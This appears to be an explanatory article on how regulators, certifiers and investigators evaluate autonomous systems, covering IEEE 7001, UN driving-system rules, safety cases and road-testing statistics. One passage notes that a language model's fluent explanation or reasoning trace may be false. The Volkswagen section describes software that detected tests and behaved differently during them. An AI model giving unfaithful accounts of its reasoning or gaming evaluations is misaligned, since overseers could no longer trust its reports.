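# Third-party verification of autonomous systems and the use of recorded behaviour in accident investigation

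## What users are told and what regulators and investigators need

Third-party verification of an autonomous system is examination by people who are not its makers, operators or customers. These systems include driverless cars, drones, care robots and AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Regulators and certifiers test a product and review its design before release, and accident investigators later examine it using whatever it recorded. Makers already tell users a good deal through manuals, screens and spoken explanations, but most of that material is of little use to outside examiners, whose job is different from a user's.

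In a hypothetical accident, a driverless taxi with one passenger turns across a cycle lane on a wet evening and hits a cyclist. A screen in the back displays the road users that the car has detected, and during the turn it shows an empty lane. The passenger wants to know what the car is doing now and whether to get out. The certifier who approved this model a year earlier had to judge how the design would cope with all the wet evenings and cyclists it was likely to meet, and she could have learned very little from a single trip. The investigator has to explain only this trip, but cannot tell from the empty lane on the screen whether the cameras missed the cyclist or the software discarded the detection as a reflection.

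User-facing disclosure is the information a system or its maker gives to people who use or encounter the system, such as through a passenger's screen, an owner's manual or a voice announcing a stop. In a whole-system evaluation, an outside regulator, certifier or investigator examines the complete system, its development and its records. A maker can tell users a great deal and still give outsiders no means of evaluating the system.

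### Basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Many have a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In the taxi, the part that recognises cyclists would almost certainly be learned. Its code contains no definition of a cyclist, so an examiner has to work out what it classifies as one from its behaviour and training data.

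Engineers build a driving system for stated conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are its operational design domain, a term from the industry standard SAE J3016. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the standard's wording. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. After the taxi accident, an investigator would want to know whether heavy rain at dusk lay inside the domain and, if not, why the car was still driving.

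In Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, the entry *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) requires the assessor to be independent of both the object's provider and user interests in the object. A taxi company that tests cars before buying them does not qualify as a third party because, although it is independent of the manufacturer, it has a customer's interest in the result.

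In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a standard that was then in draft, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) reduce verification to the question "is this system right?" and validation to "is this the right system?" Suppose the taxi's specification requires it to brake within half a second of detecting a cyclist in the cycle lane. If tests confirm that it does, the taxi passes verification. It still fails validation if real cyclists often leave the lane to avoid puddles and the specification doesn't account for this. "Verification" has a looser meaning in the phrase "third-party verification", where it covers both.

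*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. A certificate therefore covers only what the requirements cover. For example, *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what communities want from robots that support wellbeing, notes that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, does not appear to address psychological or emotional safety. A robot could meet the standard in full and still distress the person it looks after.

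### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for how transparent an autonomous system is, and to whom. It is published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. Its scope statement covers physical systems such as vehicles and care robots, and software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. It also covers systems that use machine learning, and their training data.

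Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, chaired the group that wrote the standard. The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe has five groups of stakeholders:

- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they trust it to the right degree.
- The public and bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- Certification agencies need to see how the maker verified and validated the system.
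- Incident investigators need the events that led up to an accident and, ideally, the internal decisions that preceded it.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on the material of the other groups, and may also ask about the company itself, for example whether it assessed the ethical risks of its product.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level requires a feature, and an assessor checks whether that feature is demonstrably present, not how good it is. The table gives the levels for users and investigators in the abridged form that Winfield and colleagues published for robots.

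| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that captures and plays back the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard form, with high-level decisions added |
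| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

The manual gives users general rules for how the system behaves, and the simulation lets them try those rules out. At Level 3, the system explains a particular action that has just puzzled them. At Level 4, they can ask about situations that have not happened yet. For example, the owner of a care robot could ask what it would do if she fell. A designer may skip steps for users and offer the simulation without the manual.

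The investigators' levels are cumulative. Level 1 gives them roughly what a dashboard camera would. Level 2 adds sensor inputs, commands and motor outputs recorded on one clock, so an investigator can tell a sensor failure from a brake failure. Level 3 adds decisions such as "turn" or "give way", and a common format that lets investigators read the log without the maker's private software. For level 4, the recorder needs access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface does not normally expose. Level 5 adds the designers' own tool for viewing the log, which is convenient, but an investigator who uses only that tool depends on the maker. Checking what the tool displays requires the common format from level 3.

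At the lowest level, certifiers receive documents on how the maker verified and validated the system, including a technical specification. They take less on trust at each level after that, as they gain the means to test the system themselves. In the worked examples of Winfield and colleagues, level 3 adds a high-level simulation model of the robot. Higher levels may require source code and everything else a certifier needs to repeat the maker's tests. For a system that learns, they may also require details of what the training data contained and where it came from.

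A system can meet every level for users without keeping a lasting record, and every level for investigators without giving an explanation that a lay person could follow. A high score on one scale therefore implies nothing about the score on the other, and Winfield and colleagues state that the groups are independent.

Because of this independence, the word "compliant" means little on its own. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a user manual and nothing else would pass. Winfield and colleagues call an unqualified statement of compliance misleading and want it replaced by a list of the levels reached for each group, with evidence for each. They leave the target levels to an ethical risk assessment of the product, and the draft set no specific minimum for a driverless car.

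### A toy bear with and without a recorder

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate an assessment on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear. It connects over WiFi to speech recognition and a chatbot in the cloud, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and shuffles on motorised limbs. It meets levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual that explains how to limit the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust and how to guard against hacking, and parents and children get an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys and a description of how its maker validated it, and level 2 for lawyers because they can see its ethical risk assessment.

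The bear also scores 2 for investigators, but only because Winfield and colleagues assume that its maker added the event recorder recommended in an earlier risk assessment. That assessment found that the toy logged no events, which made accidents all but impossible to investigate. Without a recorder, the bear would not reach even level 1 for investigators, but its manual, online guide and score for users would be the same, and it would presumably keep its toy-safety certificate.

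Even with the recorder, level 2 leaves a lot out. Suppose the bear tells a child to keep it warm under the bedclothes and its battery overheats, which is one of the hazards in the risk assessment. A level 2 log could preserve what the child and the bear said, but not how the chatbot, which runs outside the toy, arrived at its reply. Winfield and colleagues think level 3 is enough for investigators of another fictional product, a hospital vacuum cleaner, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a toy with a chatbot and a car with a learned component ought to need level 4.

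It is also unclear who would read the log after an accident in a private home. Winfield and Studley found that home robots fall outside the regulatory oversight that covers workplaces, and that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive oversees a care robot used in a care home, but no regulator oversees the same robot in someone's house.

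### Why an explanation cannot stand in for evidence

A good explanation leaves out whatever its audience does not need. The draft standard's definition of transparency requires information to reach people at a level of abstraction that is meaningful to them. "Slowing for cyclist" is a useful message to a taxi passenger because it omits the parked vans, the pedestrians and the traffic light that the car is also tracking. An investigator may need some of those omitted details, such as the position of a parked van.

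Evidence for regulators and investigators must be complete, because an investigator does not know in advance which detail will matter. It must be checkable, so that a second examiner can repeat the test or reread the log and reach the same answer. It must also be independent of the maker's account, which may be wrong. A similar problem came up during the drafting of IEEE 7001, when some members of the group doubted whether a system should add context to its records at all, because that context is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or mistakes.

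Explanations are more doubtful when a system has learned components. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed standards for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre while the EU's AI Act was under negotiation. They warned that some methods for explaining a model's output may not reflect how the model reached it, and that separate runs of one method can produce different explanations of the same case. A user might never notice this, but an investigator who gets two different causes for one crash cannot reach a finding from them. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered a "why did you just do that?" function to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made fluent answers easy to generate, but a fluent answer may be false, and so may a reasoning trace, the text a model produces to explain how it reached a decision.

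A convincing explanation can make evaluation worse. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, which found that explanation tools made even data scientists over-confident in a model.

Evidence cannot replace explanation. A passenger given a full log of time-stamped sensor readings could not use it to predict the car's next move. Even experts can inspect every part of a deep neural network and still not understand the behaviour of the whole. Some records also contain too little information to explain a failure. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article on the new standard, describes driverless cars that carried only simple event data recorders. The data, which companies in many cases shared voluntarily, showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

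A standard can cover record keeping much better than it covers information for users. Soler Garrido and colleagues scored a late draft of IEEE 7001 against the articles of the proposed AI Act, on a scale where 1 means full coverage in ideal detail. The draft scored 0.75 for record keeping and 0.22 for transparency and information to users. These scores are expert judgements of fit with one law, and the second is low partly because the Act lists specific items for instructions for use, many of which the draft did not cover. The scores do not show that the standard is bad for users, but a regulator who relied on it for both purposes would have found the Act's requirements on user information mostly unmet.

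### Objections to outside access

Makers have reasons to resist wide access. Source code and training data are worth money, and ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard that classifies what a maker might disclose, gives proprietary code as an example of material that is not appropriate to release. Records can also contain personal information. An explanation from RoboTED might reveal something personal about the child who owned it, and a taxi's cameras film passers-by. Secrecy is also often a first line of defence against attackers.

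If a regulator publishes the exact scenarios in which it will test a car, a manufacturer can tune the car to them, and the results no longer indicate how it drives in other situations. With a learned component, this can happen without anyone cheating if the scenarios end up in the training data.

Most of these objections are to publication, which certifiers and investigators do not need, so access can depend on role. The separate scales of IEEE 7001 already allow for this. The fictional vacuum-cleaner company, for example, tells the public what data the robot stores and why, gives certifiers a simulation, and gives investigators the log, from which it has kept out all personal data. ISO/IEC similarly distinguishes between a customer, who has to decide whether a system suits the situation, and an auditor, who has to assess whether it conforms to requirements. A regulator can likewise withhold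 some test scenarios from manufacturers.

Graded access protects trade secrets fairly well, because a certifier can read source code under a duty of confidence. It protects privacy less well. Removing personal data from a vacuum cleaner's log loses little, but in the taxi accident the images of the cyclist may be the most important part of the record, and an investigator needs them. Graded access also means that the public sees the certificate but not the evidence, and has to trust that the certifier was competent and independent.

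### How far the standard has spread

IEEE 7001 is voluntary. Winfield and Studley point out that all standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them. Even without such a requirement, British electricians follow the wiring standard BS 7671 because it is the most widely accepted way to show that they have complied with the law. There seems to be no comparable incentive to follow IEEE 7001. The IEEE approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022, lists it as active and lets anyone read it free of charge (IEEE, 2022).

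There is little evidence that the standard is being used. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it but gives no use cases. One research project, *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, applied only the user-facing half, the specifications for non-expert users, the public and bystanders. In 2025 *Who Owns The Robot?* still described the IEEE's ethics standards as emerging and the auditing of robots as limited. A company could use the levels in design work and never publish the result, so the lack of listed use cases is weak evidence that the standard is being neglected. However, Winfield and colleagues said the signs of success would be application to real systems and offshoots for particular fields such as vehicles or health care, and the working group has no active projects.

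In Europe, Soler Garrido and colleagues urged standards bodies to find ways of using the draft's material on record keeping. They also wanted tighter definitions of words such as "detailed" and "appropriate", on which two assessors could easily disagree. In August 2025 the European bodies approved the ISO/IEC taxonomy as their transparency standard, and they published it that November. It supplies a shared vocabulary but has no graded levels for investigators to rely on. The IEEE runs a certification programme for autonomous systems, CertifAIEd, but the programme's transparency criteria (IEEE, 2022) have up to three levels of their own. A product could therefore carry the IEEE's mark for transparency without ever being scored against IEEE 7001.

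## How outside bodies test and certify an autonomous system

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but vehicle safety law is compulsory, and governments enforce it in two main ways. Under type approval, used in the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority must examine and approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, used in the United States and Canada, the manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet the rules, and regulators act mostly after sale, through spot tests, investigations and recalls.

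The two regimes suit different kinds of rule. An American manufacturer must determine for itself whether it complies, so federal law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's main association, stresses this requirement in comments to the government. A type-approval authority can also apply rules that call for judgement, because its officials can exercise that judgement. This matters for automated driving, since there is no agreed test that would prove a car drives safely in general.

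Authorities often leave inspection and testing to technical services, which are outside testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV companies. The manufacturer pays. Under regulations in the Irish Statute Book, for example, the Irish approval authority charges a fee equal to what it considers its own costs for the application. Such a fee gives the authority no profit from granting approval, but a commercial technical service still has reason to want the manufacturer's next contract.

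Under a 1958 UN treaty, countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. Britain, for example, accepts UN approvals from any other authority "at face value" if they meet the required version of the rules, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *GB Type Approval Scheme*. If one authority carelessly approves a weak design, that design could therefore reach roads across much of the world.

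### The legal status of Regulation 185 and GTR 26

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task within stated conditions. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty and is meant for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) has the same technical basis but comes under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Both cover cars whose drivers may look away until the system prompts them to intervene, as well as cars that need no driver.

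The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gave the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. If that period runs its full course, this cannot happen before the end of January 2027, so no authority could yet grant an approval under the regulation in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185. Even after adoption, the regulation will not bind a member that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply it from the date of entry into force.

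GTR 26, by contrast, binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. A WP.29 vote is enough to establish a global technical regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expected GTR 26 to take effect about a month after formal notification, but said that each country must first complete its own rulemaking.

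Officials are preparing as though Regulation 185 will pass. A workshop on implementing both texts first met on 15 October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the documents of UN vehicle regulators. The accompanying guidance for authorities on interpreting the rules was due for adoption in March 2027. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, put implementation at around late 2026 or early 2027, but only the later date is still possible.

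China published its own mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027. The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own regulation, which requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation Automated Driving Systems* raises the possibility of adapting GTR 26 to Canadian law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley says the US government will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments on it until at least 31 July 2027.

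### One taxi through the approval procedure

Suppose Regulation 185 is in force and the maker of the taxi that hit the cyclist applies for approval. The authority or its technical service first audits the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car is taken out of service. Auditors might ask who has the power to stop a software release, or how the company passes safety requirements on to its camera supplier.

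An audit like this can more easily establish that procedures exist than that they work. Two July 2026 proposals for the guidance document, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, emphasise whether procedures exist. One would have auditors check whether a company has and maintains training plans, and would drop the expectation that it actively develops its staff's competence through structured training. The other would replace a reference to "effective communication channels" with one to the existence of channels.

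The maker also submits a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the taxi is acceptably safe for its stated use. In it, the maker describes the system and its operational design domain, and argues that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may do so under GTR 26, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

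Neither text gives a number for the competent and careful driver. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed to be better. An authority might therefore have to judge one manufacturer's comparison of its taxi with crash statistics for sober adults and another's use of a model of how fast an attentive driver brakes.

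Test results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads support the safety case. The authority examines these results and judges whether the simulator is credible enough to rely on. A proposal from the standards body SAE, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors point out situations the maker had not tested and request further evidence. For instance, an assessor of the taxi might notice that every test cyclist rode in dry weather.

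The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it would choose scenarios based on the taxi's functions, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and could run some of them in simulation. SAE's suggested wording in the same document would limit the tests' purpose to verifying that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate.

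An application can continue after a bad test result. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal under which the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the tests. If the manufacturer gets the same results, it develops a remedy and supplies evidence that the remedy works. If it gets different ones, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This protects the manufacturer from a faulty test rig and gives it a say in how a failure is interpreted. GTR 26 lets each country decide whether to run confirmatory tests. The EU has faced similar questions under its own regulation, and the European Commission (2025) published guidance on the tests that approval authorities conduct themselves.

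After approval, the maker has to monitor its taxis and report to the authority. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. The maker reports critical events promptly, follows up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submits safety data every year. A recorder in each vehicle supplies part of the evidence, but the maker writes the reports, so the authority learns about most near misses from the company it supervises.

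### A small safety case

A real safety case can run to thousands of pages. A fragment for the taxi, with invented numbers, is enough to show the structure:

- Claim: within its operational design domain, the taxi gives way to cyclists when it turns across a cycle lane.
- Argument: the taxi detects cyclists early enough to stop, its planning software gives way to every cyclist it detects, and it stops taking passengers when rain exceeds a set limit.
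- Evidence: in 600 wet-weather turns on a test track, the taxi detected the cyclist in time and gave way every time. Software tests found no case in which it ignored a detected cyclist.
- Counter-argument: every cyclist on the track had working lights, but some cyclists in the city have none.

The counter-argument is that the 600 results, though valid, do not establish the claim, because the claim covers all cyclists and the tests covered only those with lights. Another 600 turns with lit bicycles would not fill this gap. The maker can instead test with unlit bicycles or narrow the operational design domain, perhaps by keeping the taxi off streets with cycle lanes after dark.

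An assessor should also question how much the evidence proves, even for cyclists with lights. If the turns were independent and representative, 600 successes in a row would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about one in 200. A fleet making thousands of such turns a day would need much stronger evidence. The second part of the argument also has a gap, because the vehicle can hit a cyclist even when the planner follows its rule, if the software detected the cyclist and then discarded the detection as a reflection.

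### What UL 4600 asks of an independent assessor

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It contains long lists of hazards, design questions and known mistakes. The developer's safety case should address the items that apply and justify leaving out the others. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no road test. For the taxi, the developer would have to consider matters such as dirty sensors, unusual clothing, bad maps and passengers who misuse the doors.

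The developer first audits its own work. An independent assessor then checks whether the safety case covers what UL 4600 requires, whether its reasoning is coherent and whether the evidence supports the claims. The assessor looks for counter-arguments that the developer has missed or dismissed too easily, but does not have to repeat the test programme. A favourable assessment means the argument is well made and complete by the standard's criteria. The car can still be unsafe if, for example, the developer's data contained errors that were not apparent from the documents.

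UL 4600 also calls for the developer to keep checking the claims after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. The taxi's maker could count how often the software first detects a cyclist dangerously late. If this happens more often than assumed in the safety case, the argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. European Commission research presented in October 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested simple indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Those are good scores for such crude measures, but the data come from human drivers, and an automated system may fail in other ways.

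An assessor described as independent may still work for the developer. UL 4600 allows this if the assessor is independent of the project. GTR 26 also requires an independent review of the safety case but, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants internal reviewers to qualify if they are organisationally separate. Such reviewers may be rigorous and will know the system better than most outsiders, but they are not third parties under Electropedia's definition.

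### Requirements without a matching check

The UK found that the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 do not fully match section 8, which tells authorities how to assess them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the UK's paper, written for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting in Sydney. Some requirements had no specific assessment provision, some assessment provisions had no corresponding requirement, and others did not map directly onto each other. The UK asked whether to keep section 8 as it was, align it with the requirements, simplify it, remove it or merge it into the rest of the text.

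A requirement without an assessment provision still applies to the manufacturer, but one authority may examine compliance closely while another accepts a sentence in the safety case, and both then issue the same certificate. Other countries recognise that certificate, so they can end up accepting vehicles that were checked less closely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the draft's provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also cover authorities that receive approvals from abroad, and the UK answered that it would apply only to those that grant them.

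The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also considered whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do for lamps and tyres. A supplier that sells one system to several carmakers would then face a single detailed audit instead of several. But the requirements are hard to split, the supplier may withhold information from the carmaker, and it is unclear which of them would be legally responsible. If a self-driving taxi's software assumes a certain camera height and the carmaker mounts the camera lower, each company could have a sound safety case for its own part while the taxi fails to detect cyclists.

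### Voluntary audits of robotaxi operators

No federal authority in the United States approves the design of a driverless car before it carries passengers, although some states require operating permits. Outside audits are largely voluntary, and published ones are rare. In November 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, announced the results of two audits by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. One examined the staff who advise its cars remotely, and the other its work with police and fire crews.

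Both subjects matter because a car that cannot determine how to proceed can block a fire engine. Waymo commissioned both audits, and neither assessed how well the car drives. An approval authority would decide which parts of the safety case to examine. An operator that volunteers for an audit can choose the subject and need not publish a bad result, so the absence of critical audits is weak evidence about the industry.

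### How aviation approves learned components

Aviation regulators also approve designs before use, but they ask for much more detail about how the maker built each component. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, engineers trace code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised it. This method does not work for neural networks. A network that finds a runway in a camera image contains many numerical weights, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils.

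The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance, which it describes most fully in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The maker defines the conditions in which the network must work and shows that the training and test data represent them. The maker then trains the network, measures its performance on test data kept separate from the training data, and checks that it maintains that performance when transferred to the aircraft's computer. An examiner of the runway detector could therefore ask what proportion of the images were taken in haze, or at airports missing from the training data. In November 2025 EASA published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its work on trustworthy AI into specifications that applicants can follow.

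The American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have jointly drafted a process standard for the same purpose, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). It concentrates on models that engineers train in advance and then freeze. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN rules for cars are based on a similar assumption, that the driving software does not keep learning in the vehicle.

Regulation 185 has no separate stage equivalent to learning assurance. The safety case may include evidence about training data, but an assessor has to know to look for it. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would use company procedures to cover data, model development and model changes. It would avoid special tests of AI products and new approval for each updated model. Japan proposed separate work on end-to-end systems, in which one learned model does everything from perception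 to the driving decision.

EASA's method gives an outside examiner more to inspect, but it applies to less autonomous systems. The 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists a human or works in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later, while Regulation 185 covers driverless cars. Even a careful audit of the data cannot guarantee that a network will behave well in situations nobody thought to include.

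### Volkswagen and the limits of an official test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass an objective test and fail on the road. American authorities measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed speed pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls up during the test and down in ordinary driving.

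The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road as well, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing illegal software in about 482,000 cars, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. The company admitted that around 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software.

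Independent certifiers would probably have missed Volkswagen's cheating too if they had run only the official test. People who did not need the company's permission exposed it by measuring emissions under conditions that the software did not recognise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which followed the scandal, therefore covers market surveillance as well as approval, and authorities now check vehicles already on sale.

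Automated driving is harder to check from outside than exhaust emissions. A researcher can attach an instrument to an exhaust pipe, but cannot easily measure whether an automated taxi detected a cyclist. The authority also draws many of its confirmatory scenarios from the manufacturer's own safety case, so similar scenarios may already be in the training data. Unannounced tests on public roads would help, though traffic makes them hard to repeat.

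### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Employees on Boeing's payroll did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lacks the staff to examine every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to determine on its behalf whether an aircraft complies with its regulations.

MCAS, a new feature of the Boeing 737 MAX, was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

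The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had not kept the FAA's certification documents up to date with the changes to MCAS. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees and limited what the agency could delegate on new safety-critical features.

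Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing's engineers had made poor assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and an outside examiner with the same documents might have accepted them. The FAA also could not have taken all the work back, because much of the expertise was at Boeing. But it needed someone who had enough knowledge and time to notice that MCAS had changed, and who had no reason to keep quiet about it.

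The technical services that assess automated cars are separate companies, which makes them more independent than Boeing's employees were. They still depend on manufacturers for fees and for nearly all the information in a safety case. An authority can reduce that dependence by choosing the assessor itself, reading some of the evidence directly, and rotating assessors between companies. However, rotation makes assessors less useful in one respect, because they become less familiar with each system.

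### Industry objections to the safety-case approach

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members are among the companies that authorities would examine, supported the vote to adopt GTR 26 but set out detailed objections to it in February 2026. The Alliance argues that the safety case should be "the meaningful proof of safety". It mainly objects to requiring an outsider to accept the safety case before the car goes on sale.

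The Alliance's complaint about the "competent and careful driver" standard is hard to dismiss, because nobody has defined this driver in measurable terms. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". For now, the Alliance would instead use the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is no easier to measure. If the metrics do not exist, a regulator has very little to judge except arguments that a system is safe. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

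The Alliance also says that a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" is unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. A narrow reading of "cause" would answer part of this objection, since a taxi that stops properly at a red light does not cause the crash when another car hits it from behind. It would not settle whether a taxi causes a collision with a cyclist who appears from behind a van, if the taxi could have avoided the collision only by driving more slowly than most people do.

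A further objection is that good procedures do not guarantee a safe car, and that third-party review does not remove the subjectivity. Two competent assessors may disagree about the taxi and the unlit cyclists. But objective tests have the weakness that Volkswagen exploited, and in a safety case the maker must at least state assumptions that an assessor can challenge. The two approaches work better together, with fixed tests for braking and the like, and safety cases for situations that no list of tests can cover.

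According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that GTR 26 envisages. It adds that the text sets no time limit for decisions and no appeals process, and that heavy documentation could slow software improvements. The EU's experience with its own regulation partly answers these objections. A 2026 EU amendment keeps assessment with approval authorities or their technical services, though the existence of assessors does not prove that there are enough good ones. The Alliance instead proposes that US officials audit documents and concentrate on cars already in use, which would let both improvements and mistakes reach the road sooner.

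The Alliance's last major worry is disclosure. A safety case reveals design choices and test methods, and American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents in lawsuits. It therefore wants confidentiality agreements for every reviewer, redacted public versions and limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions in court. Such limits might encourage engineers to write down their doubts, but could also prevent an injured cyclist from using a document that shows the maker knew about the risk involving unlit bicycles.

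## How much road testing and simulation can show

An outside body could judge an automated car by letting it drive and counting the crashes. This needs less expert judgement than reviewing a safety case, and it works well for frequent kinds of crash. But deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive enormous distances before anyone can estimate its death rate reliably.

### The mileage calculation

Suppose a car has the same small probability r of a failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r keeps driving until a car with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of such a clean run:

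e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet averages at least a given distance between failures requires driving about three times that distance without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The same rule gives an upper limit of one failure in 200 turns for the taxi that passed 600 wet-weather turns.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so n is 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, but a company can hardly put that many on the road before anyone knows whether they are safe.

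Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would have a 45% chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

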